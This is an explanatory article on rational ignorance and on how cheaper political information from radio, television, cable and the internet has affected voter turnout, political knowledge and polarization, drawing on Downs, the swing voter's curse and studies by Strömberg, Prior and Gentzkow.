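# How Cheaper Political Information Affects Turnout, Knowledge and Polarization

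## Rational ignorance and how the effects of cheaper information are measured

Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because the cost of learning exceeds the likely benefit. The American economist Anthony Downs applied the idea to elections in 1957, and economists and political scientists still start from it to explain why so many voters know so little about politics. The theory seems to imply that radio, television, the internet and now AI chatbots, by making political information cheaper, should have left people better informed and more likely to vote. This prediction is hard to test, partly because "cheaper" can mean several things and partly because the people who take up a new medium are rarely typical of the population.

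### Downs's argument

Downs, in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), imagined a citizen who votes for whichever party will benefit them more. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, a book published the same year, he called the gap between the two parties' benefits the "party differential". Working it out is laborious because the voter has to find every area where the parties would govern differently, estimate what each difference is worth to them, and add up the results. The philosopher Adam Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, adds that voters need to know which officials are responsible for which outcomes and which problems a government can reasonably solve.

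The return on this effort is very small. Information helps a voter only if it moves their vote from the worse party to the better one and that vote decides the election. This almost never happens in a large electorate, so Downs concluded that "even a trivial cost of procuring information outweighs its return." He did not regard ignorance as apathy. An informed electorate would serve most people better, but everyone shares in that benefit whether or not they did any reading, so each person has reason to leave the reading to others. Governments solve similar problems by compelling people to pay taxes, but they can hardly compel people to be well informed. Downs thought the most any democracy had done was to make schoolchildren take civics.

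Downs argued that free news would not solve the problem, because it still takes time to absorb. He added that a rational citizen will not even use all the free information available, in a passage from his book quoted in an economics textbook chapter (Whatcom Community College's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*). He did not count the time people spend on information they pick up without trying, from small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the car radio, because nobody chooses to spend that time in order to vote better.

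He also accepted that a rational person might become well informed for four reasons. They may enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. Knowledge is most useful for lobbying, because only a few specialists compete for influence over any one policy.

A common objection is that voters do not need all this information, because they can take cues from parties, newspapers and people they trust. Gibbons replies that voters who use cues still have to find out which ones are reliable, and that this takes much of the effort the cues were meant to save.

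### The calculus of voting

Later writers put the decision to vote into a short inequality. A person votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the probability that the voter's ballot decides the election, and B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins instead of the other. D is what the voter gets from voting itself, whoever wins, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty, a chance to express loyalty or an enjoyable outing. C is the cost of voting, including the trip to the polls and any time spent reading up beforehand.

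Suppose the chance of deciding the election is one in ten million and the voter would be $10,000 better off under the better candidate. Then pB is $10,000 divided by 10,000,000, or a tenth of a cent. That is the most an informed vote can be worth to the voter, and someone who would have picked the better candidate anyway gains nothing from reading up. If reading up takes an hour, and the voter values an hour at $15, the cost is 15,000 times the return. If new technology cuts the hour to a minute, the cost falls to 25 cents, which is still 250 times the return. To break even, the voter would have to finish in about a quarter of a second. Unless duty, interest or enjoyment adds to the benefit, staying ignorant is rational at any reading speed a person could manage.

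The one-in-ten-million figure is, if anything, too high. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls from the week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that each state would be both tied and necessary for victory. They got about one in ten million in the four most favourable states (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado) and one in 60 million for the average voter.

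Scholars disagree about p, the probability that one vote decides an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) describes models that treat voters as weighted coins and set p to the probability that the tosses split exactly evenly. If either candidate has a lead, that practically never happens, and the expected benefit of a vote is far less than a millionth of a penny. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), find such tiny probabilities implausible because more than 500 US congressional races in the past century were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes each. They reason that if each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of n votes, the final margin could fall anywhere in a range 0.12n votes wide. A tie is one point in that range, so p is about 1/(0.12n). The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar result in *A new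 argument for estimating the probability* (2024), proving that p cannot be much below 1/n in a contested election with a single level of counting.

The dispute hardly matters to a purely selfish voter. Edlin and colleagues calculate that with a million voters, a vote is worth less than 10 cents even to someone with $10,000 at stake. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who cares about other people. As the electorate grows, the chance of deciding the election shrinks, but the number of people affected by the result grows at about the same rate, so the expected social value of a vote stays about the same. If a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, a vote in their close election has an expected social value of $250. A voter who counts a stranger's dollar as ten cents of their own would value that vote at $25.

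The same calculation for 2008, with roughly 300 million Americans, gives about $30 in the closest states and $5 for the average voter. So for a mildly altruistic voter in an average state, an hour's reading at $15 isn't worth it, but a minute's reading at 25 cents is. This seems to be the case where cheaper information should matter most. The calculation assumes that the reading turns a wrong vote into a right one, though, and Gibbons accepts an argument by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that only a small, unusually well-placed minority can count on that.

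D also complicates the forecast in another way. Surveys find that most citizens believe in a duty to vote, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people seem to understand it as a duty to turn up and regard nearly any good-faith vote as acceptable. Suppose two citizens each get $10 of satisfaction from voting, and the trip costs each of them $8. The first refuses to vote without reading up, which costs another $5, and so stays at home. If reading up cost only 10 cents, this person would vote. The second is content to vote uninformed, so he or she votes in both cases and has no reason to read anything. The Whatcom Community College textbook gives the standard forecast that turnout should rise as an informed vote gets cheaper, other things being equal. That holds to the extent that non-voters resemble the first citizen, including those who abstain to leave the choice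 to better-informed people (a motive that theorists call the swing voter's curse).

### Three meanings of "cheaper"

In the simplest case, information becomes cheaper when the same content takes less money or time to get. For example, a newspaper drops its paywall, or a website condenses a forty-page manifesto into one page. In the calculus, this lowers the cost term, C, and changes nothing else.

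"Cheaper" information can also mean more news. When a town gets its first local paper, residents can learn things about the mayor that they could not easily have found out before. They may also hear more about local politics by accident, from neighbours who read the paper.

Most big changes in media fit neither description, because television, broadband and smartphones made news and entertainment cheaper at the same time. Downs defined the cost of information as what a person gives up to get it, above all in time. A new medium can therefore cut the price of news to zero and still raise its cost, because people who spend half an hour on the news may now be giving up a film instead of a dull evening. It can also reduce the amount of news people see by accident, if they stop sitting through the news while they wait for something else. A study of broadband and a study of newspaper closures may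 therefore reach different conclusions without either being wrong.

### The outcomes

Turnout is the share of eligible voters who vote, though some studies divide by registered voters instead. If a district has 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 700 register and 490 vote, turnout is 49% on the first definition and 70% on the second.

Researchers measure political knowledge by counting correct answers to factual questions about candidates, parties, policies or current events. The score depends on which questions they ask. For example, a voter who fails a quiz on national politics may know a lot about the local school board.

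Polarization comes in two kinds. Ideological polarization is the movement of people's policy views from the centre towards opposing poles. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Surveys often record this warmth on a scale from 0 to 100, so somebody who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. That gap can widen even if their views on tax or immigration do not change.

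These outcomes need not improve together. For example, a free partisan news channel might reach a town and teach viewers where the candidates stand, raising the average score on a ten-question quiz from four to five. Viewers might also come to dislike the other party more, widening the average gap in warmth from 40 to 50. If a few people were put off and stayed at home, turnout might slip from 60% to 59%. The channel would then have improved knowledge but worsened polarization and turnout. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a real experiment in which deactivating Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reduced both people's knowledge of the news and their political polarization.

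### Separating causes from correlations

People who follow the news vote more than people who do not, but this is weak evidence that news raises turnout, because people who care about politics tend to do both. Ideally, researchers would compare the same person with and without the news. Since nobody can observe both, they look for two groups that differ in their access to information and in as little else as possible.

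Many media studies rely on staggered rollouts, in which a new technology reaches some places years before others. Researchers compare the change in the early places with the change over the same period in places that don't yet have it. If turnout rises from 50% to 53% where broadband has arrived and from 48% to 50% where it has not, the estimated effect is one percentage point. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) describes a well-known comparison of this type by David Card and Alan Krueger, who followed fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, which had not. The method assumes that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. This may not hold for broadband, since companies tend to build first where customers are richer or more numerous.

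When people choose whether to use a new medium, researchers can estimate its effect with an instrumental variable, which is something close to random that affects the outcome only by changing who uses the medium. Suppose hills weaken a radio signal in some villages, and the villages are otherwise alike. If 30% of people listen where the signal is strong and 10% where it is weak, the strong signal raises listening by 20 percentage points. Suppose turnout is also one percentage point higher where the signal is strong. If listening explains the whole difference in turnout, the difference must come from the extra 20% who listen, so listening raised their turnout by 1 divided by 0.2, or five percentage points. The estimate is wrong if the hills also affect turnout in some other way, for instance by making the trip to the polls longer.

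Both numbers in this example are correct, but they measure different effects. One point is the effect of access, averaged over everyone the signal reaches. Five points is the effect of use, and it applies only to people who listened because the signal reached them. This restriction, which Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s, excludes people who would have found a way to listen anyway and people who never tune in. Somebody predicting how a new transmitter will affect a county needs the first number, because the second would greatly overestimate the effect.

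Randomized trials assign access by lot, which removes most doubts about whether the groups were alike to begin with, but people given access may not use it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people in China free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and the habit lasted after the encouragement ended. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. A trial that offered only access would have shown almost no effect, which could have been misread as evidence that the information itself made no difference.

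Trials miss the wider changes that a real rollout brings, because they usually change the media diet of a few hundred or a few thousand people while everything around them stays the same. Mobile broadband, for example, altered how candidates reach voters and how movements organise, as the Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026) points out, and it can also take readers and advertisers away from newspapers. Rollout studies capture the combined effect of these changes but cannot separate the effect of each.

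### Four views

Researchers hold four main views of what cheaper information does. The first, which is closest to the textbook forecast, is that it leads more people to vote. The second is that cheaper media draws many people away from politics by giving them more enjoyable things to do. The third is that cheaper information polarizes voters, who use it to find news that favors their own side. The fourth, which is closest to Downs's own view, is that most voters lack the motive to learn, rather than the means, so even much cheaper information will change little.

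## The view that cheaper information brings more people to vote

People who know a lot about politics are far more likely to vote than people who know little. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) cites a study of the 1988 US presidential election in which nearly nine in ten of the best-informed tenth of respondents voted, compared with two in ten of the least-informed tenth. Much of this gap probably reflects interest in politics rather than knowledge. But if knowledge accounts for even a quarter of it, making the least-informed group as knowledgeable as the best-informed would raise its turnout by about 17 percentage points.

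### Lower costs and greater confidence

Information can raise turnout among people who will not vote until they have read up, because it makes deciding easier. *No Midcost Democracy* (2025), a theoretical paper on election design, lists clearer explanatory material, easier registration and extra polling stations as ways for governments to lower the cost of voting. In its model, however, partisans always vote and everyone else votes only if they think their vote might make a difference. The paper concludes that governments should avoid intermediate voting costs, so reducing a high cost to an intermediate one is not necessarily an improvement.

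Information can also make people more confident in their choice. Matsusaka (1995), in *Explaining Voter Turnout Patterns*, argues that people get more out of voting the surer they are that they are backing the right candidate. To see why, suppose a voter picks the better candidate with probability r. If that vote decides the election, the voter gains B with probability r and loses B with probability 1 − r, so in the calculus of voting the expected benefit is not pB but

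pB(2r − 1)

Someone who is guessing (r = 0.5) gets nothing from voting, someone who is 75% sure gets half of pB, and someone who is certain gets all of it. A voter can become more certain without spending time on the information, for instance when a colleague explains the ballot measure over lunch.

But pB may be only a tenth of a cent, and then going from a guess to certainty is also worth only a tenth of a cent. Confidence can matter much more if it affects the satisfaction people get from voting itself. Strömberg suggests that people may feel a duty to make an informed choice, so voting satisfies them more when they know what the candidates have promised.

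The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the cost of information keeps people from voting, cheaper information should bring out those who already wanted to know more. If a lack of confidence keeps them from voting, information should bring them out once they have it, but they may never look for it, however cheap it is. An experiment that gives people information can therefore show that confidence matters without showing that making the information cheaper would have had any effect.

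Both explanations also have to account for the fall in US turnout after 1960, even as Americans became better educated and news became more plentiful. Matsusaka offers an explanation based on his model. Houser, Morton and Stratmann (2008), in *Turned Off or Turned Out?*, point to research showing that much of the apparent fall arose because official figures counted non-citizens and disenfranchised felons as eligible voters, but they accept that turnout did fall in the 1960s.

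### The swing voter's curse

Matsusaka's account works only if voting takes some time or effort. If it takes none, even someone who is 51% sure should vote, because a small expected benefit is better than none. But many people who are already in the voting booth leave part of the ballot blank. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor and only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution, so at least 960,000 people voted for governor and skipped the amendment. Fatigue can't explain this, since constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot.

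Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) argue in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that uninformed people often abstain because their votes would do harm. In their example, three people choose between two candidates by majority vote. All three want the more competent candidate to win, but only one knows who that is. If the other two guess, they outvote the informed voter whenever both guess wrong, which happens one time in four. If both abstain, the informed voter decides and the more competent candidate always wins.

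If only one of them abstains, the group still errs one time in four. The remaining guesser is wrong half the time, which produces a tie, and the coin then picks the wrong candidate half of those times. A guesser therefore loses nothing by abstaining, and gains if the other guesser abstains too.

The same logic can apply to people with a fairly strong opinion. Feddersen and Pesendorfer imagine an electorate choosing between the status quo and a new policy whose cost is uncertain. The uninformed voters are 90% sure that the cost is high and the status quo is better. At least one other voter knows the truth. Suppose that all the uninformed voters back the status quo. If they are right, the informed voters back it too, and no single vote matters because the result is unanimous. An uninformed vote can change the result only if somebody has voted for the new policy, which happens only when the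 new policy is better and a vote for the status quo is therefore a mistake.

Switching sides doesn't solve the problem. If all the uninformed voters backed the new policy, their ballots would matter only when the status quo was better. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to informed voters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that wins an oil lease has often paid too much, because winning means that every other bidder thought the lease was worth less. Their proof contained an error, but Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*.

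This gives a clear reason to expect informed people to vote more. In the full model, some voters are partisans who back one side whatever the facts, and the rest are independents who want whichever candidate suits the facts. Some uninformed independents vote for the side with fewer partisans, to cancel out the other side's head start, and the others abstain. If there are enough uninformed independents to do this, the share of a large electorate that abstains is roughly

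(share who are independents) × (share of independents who are uninformed) − (gap between the two partisan camps)

Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which 36% of voters are partisans of one side, 28% are partisans of the other and 36% are independents. One independent in ten is informed. Abstention is then 0.36 × 0.9 − 0.08, or about 24%. If a new source of information raised the informed share of independents to half, abstention would fall to 0.36 × 0.5 − 0.08, or 10%.

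The winning margin in this example would also grow, from about 5% of the votes to 20%. More people would vote even though each had a smaller chance of deciding the election. The argument is therefore more robust than Matsusaka's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on p being large enough to make anyone's trip to the polls worthwhile.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer accept that if voting takes effort and has no benefit apart from its effect on the result, almost nobody in a large electorate will vote, informed or not. Their model therefore fits best when duty or habit brings people to the polls and information determines how much of the ballot they fill in. It also assumes that informed and uninformed independents want broadly the same thing. A tenant who suspects that the best-informed voters are all landlords has little reason to leave a rent-control measure to them.

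Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested the theory in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009). As Houser and colleagues describe the set-up, the experimenters chose one of two jars at random. Each jar held nine white balls and three coloured ones, which were red in one jar and yellow in the other. Each participant drew a ball from the chosen jar, and only a coloured ball showed which jar it was. Participants then voted for a jar or abstained, and everybody received 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

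As the theory predicts, informed participants voted and many uninformed ones abstained. When the experimenters added computer voters that always chose red, uninformed participants began to vote yellow to cancel them out, even when they knew yellow was the less likely jar. Participants did not compensate fully, but overall turnout and winning margins were close to the theory's predictions.

Information had a weaker effect when it came from candidates. In the experiment by Houser and colleagues, candidates paid for truthful advertisements, each showing one voter which candidate was better for everyone. The advertisements increased voting, but by much less than the coloured balls had, because many uninformed participants voted anyway. Houser and colleagues think these participants voted partly because the experiment had assigned everyone to a party. In another version, each advertisement by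 the winner reduced voters' payoffs, to imitate favours promised to donors. This made informed participants less likely to vote.

### Evidence from real elections

The best-known field test took place in Copenhagen. In 1996 the city set up local administrations in four of its fifteen districts to run services such as schools and elderly care. In a citywide referendum in 2000, voters decided whether all districts or none should have them. Lassen (2005), in *The Effect of Information on Voter Turnout*, used the pilot as a natural experiment. Residents of the four districts had lived with the system, so they were more likely to have a view of it whether or not they cared about politics.

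According to the psychologist Christian Jarrett's summary, *'Informed' people more likely to vote* (2005), the study used a survey of 2,026 residents. It counted people as informed if they said the pilot had gone well, badly or somewhere in between, and as uninformed if they had no opinion. More people were informed in the pilot districts, and more of them voted. Lassen used the difference between districts as an instrumental variable and found that being informed had a sizeable, statistically significant effect on the chance of voting.

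Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. People can have an opinion without knowing the facts, so the study may have measured something closer to the confidence Matsusaka describes than to political knowledge. People in the pilot districts also had more at stake, because the vote could abolish an administration that was already running their children's schools. If this led some of them to vote whether or not they felt informed, the estimate is too high.

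The pilot taught residents about decentralization in the course of daily life, which is hard to reproduce with a website. It didn't make information easier to look up. Copenhagen is therefore good evidence that people vote more when they have formed a view, but it only weakly supports the claim that easier reading will lead them to form one.

Høgh and Larsen (2016), in *Can Information Increase Turnout in European Parliament Elections?*, studied a one-day workshop on EU politics that some Danish first-time voters attended before the 2014 European Parliament election. They attended for reasons unrelated to their own interest in the subject. They knew more about the election than comparable first-time voters who had not attended, and they were more likely to vote in it.

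The workshop took a whole day, far more time than most people would choose to devote to preparing for a European election. Like the Copenhagen pilot, it delivered information to people who had not gone looking for it. A day of discussing the EU with others may also have increased their interest in the election or reminded them that it was coming, so the facts they learned may not explain the whole effect. First-time voters may also respond more than older people because they have not yet formed a habit of voting or staying at home.

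Radio is the closest example of a real fall in the price of information. Less than 1% of Americans used a radio in 1920, and by 1940 around 80% of households had one. Radio reached remote farms where newspapers were expensive to deliver, and people who could not read could listen. Stations broadcast politics regularly. The two main parties spent nearly $5 million on radio in the 1932 presidential campaign. In the 1940 campaign, 52% of voters polled named radio as their principal source of information, and 38% named newspapers.

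Strömberg compared changes in radio ownership with changes in voting for governor across US counties between 1920 and 1940. He measured votes per head of the whole population, including children, so the levels look low by modern standards. When the share of households with a radio rose by ten percentage points more in one county than in another, votes per head rose by about 1.1 points more. He concludes that about one in ten people who got a radio started to vote because of it. Votes per head rose from 25% to 37% over the period, and his estimate implies that radio produced about eight of those twelve points.

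This is a very large effect for a new medium, and its exact size is doubtful because richer and better-connected counties bought radios first, and their turnout may have been rising faster anyway. Strömberg later estimated a smaller effect, of about seven points for a county going from no radios to one in every household, which would explain between five and six of the twelve points. His results also held when he predicted radio ownership from woodland and from how well the ground conducts radio signals, both of which affect reception.

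The estimates that Strömberg considers most relevant use changes between 1920 and 1930, before the New Deal began. This reduces the concern that the results reflect the relief programmes of the 1930s, which could have brought people to the polls by giving them more to vote about.

Governors behaved as if radio had made listeners better informed, though nobody surveyed what listeners in each county knew. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), the published version of the study, Strömberg reports that counties with many listeners received more New Deal relief money, even after he controlled for poverty and unemployment. In the 1999 version, he estimated that a county with a radio ownership rate 18 percentage points higher received 11% more relief. He attributes most of the difference to listeners hearing what politicians had promised and voting accordingly, and only a little to higher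 turnout.

Radio made political news easier to get for people who wanted it, and it also reached people who had not looked for it. A farmer could now follow an election without a newspaper, and a family that had bought a set for the music heard the news as well. Strömberg's figures cannot fully separate these effects. Turnout rose more in rural counties and in counties with many illiterate people, where radio saved people the most trouble, which is some evidence that easier access mattered. But the same people had also been the least likely to come across political news by accident. The mix of programmes must have mattered too, since television also brought free news into the home and yet seems to have lowered turnout.

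### When voters choose whether to learn

The Danish studies, and to some extent the radio study, show what happens when information reaches people who did not seek it. Theory is less encouraging about people who must decide whether to learn. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) repeats Downs's point that majority rule gives each voter little reason to learn. Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected that if voters in their model could buy information, only those who could get it for almost nothing would do so.

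Cheaper information may not bring more people to vote, even in a tiny group. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) analyses one expert and two non-experts, who can each pay to become better informed. If information is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) in which both non-experts pay for it and vote. But there is always another equilibrium in which neither does and only the expert votes. If one non-expert abstains, the other gains nothing by paying to become as well informed as the expert, because their vote would either match the expert's or force a tie.

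Gersbach, Kravchenko and Martinelli (2026), in *Is Cheaper Democracy Better?*, study how electorates of any size respond when new technology makes information cheaper. They find that if there is only one equilibrium and few people were initially informed, cheaper information increases participation and makes the majority more likely to choose correctly. The opposite, which they call the odd-electorate paradox, can happen only if the number of voters is odd.

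A group of three shows how an odd number of informed voters can matter. Suppose that people who become informed are right 70% of the time, that everyone else abstains, and that a coin toss settles ties, including when nobody votes. The first informed voter raises the group's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 70%. The second adds nothing, because when two equally accurate voters disagree, a coin toss is as likely to be right as either of them. The third can break a tie, which raises the chance to 78.4%. Becoming informed therefore adds 20 percentage points for someone who expects nobody else to do so, nothing for someone who expects one other person to, and 8.4 points for someone who expects both to.

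Suppose each person learns with a probability of 90%. Learning is worth 7 points to each of them on average. If it also costs the equivalent of 7 points, nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. If the cost falls to 6.2 points, each person learns only 80% of the time in the matching equilibrium, and the group's chance of choosing correctly falls from 76% to 74%.

The same group could settle in a different equilibrium, where people learn more often after the same price cut, about 60% of the time instead of about 51%, and the group becomes more accurate. The paradoxical case is also unstable, because if people expected others to learn slightly more often, they would all want to learn. So the paradox is a weak reason to worry about cheap information in practice.

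Gersbach and colleagues also find that better information does not always lead more people to learn, and can make the majority less accurate. In the group of three, if informed voters were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, a third informed voter would make the majority only 4.3 percentage points more accurate, so each person would have more reason to leave the learning to the other two.

Their result for large electorates is a more serious problem for the view that cheaper information raises turnout. As the electorate grows, the share of voters who choose to become informed approaches zero, as long as information has any cost at all. Once a handful of voters are informed, one more adds too little to justify the cost, whether the electorate has a thousand voters or a hundred million. The number of informed voters approaches a Poisson distribution, which describes how many people do something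 when very many people each have a very small chance of doing it.

For example, if three people learn on average, there is a 5% chance that nobody does. If cheaper information raised the average to six, that chance would fall to 0.25%. The majority would be more likely to choose correctly, but only three more people in an electorate of a million would learn, on average.

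## The view that cheaper media draws many people away from politics

If very few people study politics on purpose, much of what voters know may come from the accidental learning that Downs left out of his calculations. A new medium can make news cheaper while also making this kind of learning less common.

### Prior's argument

Cable television and the internet gave Americans far more political information, yet average knowledge and turnout barely changed. The political scientist Markus Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that two opposite changes offset each other. People who like news used the new channels and websites to learn more and became more likely to vote, while people who prefer entertainment used them to avoid the news and became less informed and less likely to vote.

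In the 1960s and 1970s, the three national networks' dinner-time newscasts had a combined market share of almost 90%. Many viewers had not sat down to watch the news. Audience research suggested that people first decided to watch television and then chose whatever they disliked least. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or someone else wanted to see them. Someone waiting for a comedy might therefore watch ten minutes on a Senate race, and people learn even from news they had no interest in seeing.

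Cable gave that person a film to watch instead, so they could stop seeing the news even if their interest in politics stayed the same. Prior suspects that Americans were never as interested in politics as the old ratings implied. He cites a study showing that cable subscribers, especially the less informed ones, were less likely to watch presidential debates than similar people with only broadcast channels.

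Suppose a town has 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 400 like news and 600 prefer entertainment. Before cable arrives, 65% of the news fans and 60% of the entertainment fans vote, so turnout is 62%. Cable then raises turnout among the news fans to 80% and lowers it among the entertainment fans to 51%. The town gains 60 voters and loses 54, so overall turnout rises slightly, to 62.6%. But the turnout gap between the groups grows from 5 percentage points to 29.

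If only 300 people in the town liked news, the same changes would add 45 voters and remove 63, and turnout would fall by almost two points. In *From Low Choice to High Choice*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, Prior writes that his theory does not predict which change will be larger. A flat national turnout rate is therefore weak evidence for or against the theory, and a test has to look at the gap in turnout between people who like news and people who don't.

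### Prior's survey

Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly selected US residents in early 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in April 2003. He showed them a list of programme types, including sitcoms, sports, soap operas and news, and asked them to rank their four favourites and mark any they really disliked. Only 5% ranked news first, and 3% said they disliked it. Half neither put it in their top four nor said they disliked it. He also tested their political knowledge and asked whether they had cable or satellite television and whether they used the internet on a home computer.

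Among people with neither cable nor home internet, a preference for news made almost no difference to what they knew in 2003, after controlling for what they knew a year earlier. Among people with both, those who ranked news first answered about two more questions out of 15 correctly than those who disliked it, a difference of 27%. By comparison, the difference between the most and least educated respondents was about 9%.

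Voting in the 2002 House elections followed a similar pattern. Prior estimated that having both cable and the internet raised the chance of voting from about 65% to 82% among people who put news in their top three. It lowered the chance from about 69% to 64% among people who were indifferent to news or disliked it. The second group was nearly twice as large, but its drop was so much smaller than the first group's rise that these figures imply a slight increase in average turnout.

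The survey is good evidence that taste predicts knowledge and voting much better among people who have more choice. Prior controlled for earlier knowledge and for whether people said they had voted in 2000, so it is hard to argue that news fans with cable had simply always been better informed. But he did not observe people before and after they first got cable. People choose whether to subscribe, and only about 14% of the respondents had neither cable nor home internet, so the comparison depends on a small and probably unusual group. Even they could browse the web, because the survey company gave every participant a device for doing so on a television. Prior thinks this would, if anything, make his estimate of the internet's effect too low.

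Older surveys partly confirm the result. In data from 1996 to 2000, taste mattered more to both knowledge and turnout among people with cable than among those without it. Internet access widened the turnout gap but not the knowledge gap. These surveys included no question about taste, so Prior inferred it from how often people watched the news compared with shows such as *Jeopardy* and *Jerry Springer*. The results help address the worry that the keenest news and entertainment fans might have been the first to sign up. The share of Americans with both cable and the internet rose from 15% to 53% over these years, which must have brought in many people with milder tastes, yet the turnout gap persisted.

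If Prior is right, making news even cheaper will do little for people who have stopped watching it. He suggested that political advertisements were more likely than news to reach them, because advertisements interrupt the programmes people have chosen.

### How television lowered turnout in the United States

Television's arrival allows a better test of whether a new medium can reduce turnout, because people in some places could not get it for years, even if they wanted it. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow used these delays to estimate television's effect on turnout.

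The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, authorised commercial television from July 1941. Less than a year later, the government banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war. The FCC issued more than 100 new licences between 1946 and 1948, then stopped because it had left too little space on the spectrum between neighbouring markets, so their signals interfered. This freeze lasted from September 1948 until April 1952.

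Because of the ban and the freeze, television reached some places before the war, others from the late 1940s and the rest in 1952 or later. Within about five years of its arrival, 80% of households in many counties were watching an average of four and a half hours a day.

Television stations opened first in big, rich cities, where turnout might have been about to fall anyway. To separate the effect of television from other changes in cities, Gentzkow looked at rural counties within reach of city stations. Chicago's stations served Cook County, which had 4,726 people per square mile, but also Newton County in Indiana, which had 27 and got television early only because it was close enough to Chicago. If some change in city life had caused the fall in turnout, turnout in Newton County should have kept following the pattern in other rural counties that were still waiting for television. Gentzkow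 found that television lowered turnout even when he compared only the most thinly populated third of counties with one another.

Using data from roughly 3,000 counties, he estimated that each year of television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 0.2 percentage points of the eligible electorate, or 2 points per decade. In presidential years the estimate was 0.07 points a year, which he could not distinguish from zero.

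Outside the South, off-year turnout was about 11 points lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s. In Gentzkow's preferred model, television had lowered off-year turnout by 5.6 points by 1970, or half of this decline. For presidential elections, he attributes 3.1 points of a 13-point decline to television, or about a quarter. These shares are much less certain than the direction of the off-year effect. Other versions of the model put the off-year loss between 4.1 and 9.5 points, partly because the data cannot show how quickly television's effect wore off. It would have taken 6 years in one version and 93 in another.

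Gentzkow's explanation is that television took people's time away from older media that carried more political news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and the full text of a 1950s bulletin would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Network radio had about seven times as much scheduled news. Local stations usually gave half an hour to news, but 20 minutes of that went to sport and weather.

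A national survey from the 1952 election, held just after the freeze ended, supports this explanation. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely than similar people elsewhere to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have followed it on the radio. Among those who intended to vote, people in television counties were 25 points less likely to name a real candidate they planned to support for the House of Representatives, the most local race in the survey, but about as likely as others to name one for senator or governor. After the election, voters in television counties were also worse at naming the candidates they had backed for the House and the Senate.

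This evidence is weaker than the turnout results because it compares different places at one point in time. The 25-point estimate also has a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

The timing of the losses is more persuasive. Television reduced turnout most in off-year elections, which newspapers covered and television largely ignored. If it had simply kept people at home, it should have reduced turnout by a similar amount in presidential years. Off-year elections might be more sensitive to any influence because they attract less attention, so Gentzkow also compared television markets with different numbers of congressional districts. A station whose signal covers many districts can give little time to any one race. He found that about six extra districts made television's off-year effect 18% stronger and left its presidential-year effect unchanged. However, television had no clearly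 larger effect on people's ability to name House candidates in markets with many districts, which does not fit this explanation.

Radio seems to have raised turnout, perhaps because it didn't displace newspapers the way television did. People can read a newspaper while listening to the radio, and newspaper circulation per head began to fall sharply when television arrived but not when radio did.

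### Why television had different effects in Norway and Canada

If television lowered American turnout because it offered a lot of entertainment and little politics, a different mix of programmes might have had a different effect. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (Sørensen, 2016) uses four decades of turnout figures from Norwegian municipalities to study the spread of state television in the 1960s and 1970s. Geography largely determined when each place could receive a signal, so early access had little to do with how politically active the residents already were. The study found that state television raised turnout, the opposite of Gentzkow's result.

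Before Norway liberalized broadcasting in 1981, its state broadcaster had no commercial rival, so people who turned on the television for entertainment also got the news. Cable television then began to spread. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell where more homes had cable. People there also came across less political information in the media. Turnout fell most among people with less schooling, who watched the most cable television.

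Together, the Norwegian studies fit Prior's argument well. A single public channel brought politics to people who had not asked for it, and additional channels made politics easier to avoid. The studies also suggest that public television raises turnout and commercial television lowers it, but in Canada the reverse was true.

Until 1958, the Canadian government allowed only one television station in each market, either public or private, so viewers could not choose between them. In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) found that public and private stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, and that daily newspapers lost readers at similar rates in both kinds of district. But private stations broadcast more than twice as much local information as public ones, because it was cheap to produce and offset the cost of importing American shows. Public stations concentrated on national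 news.

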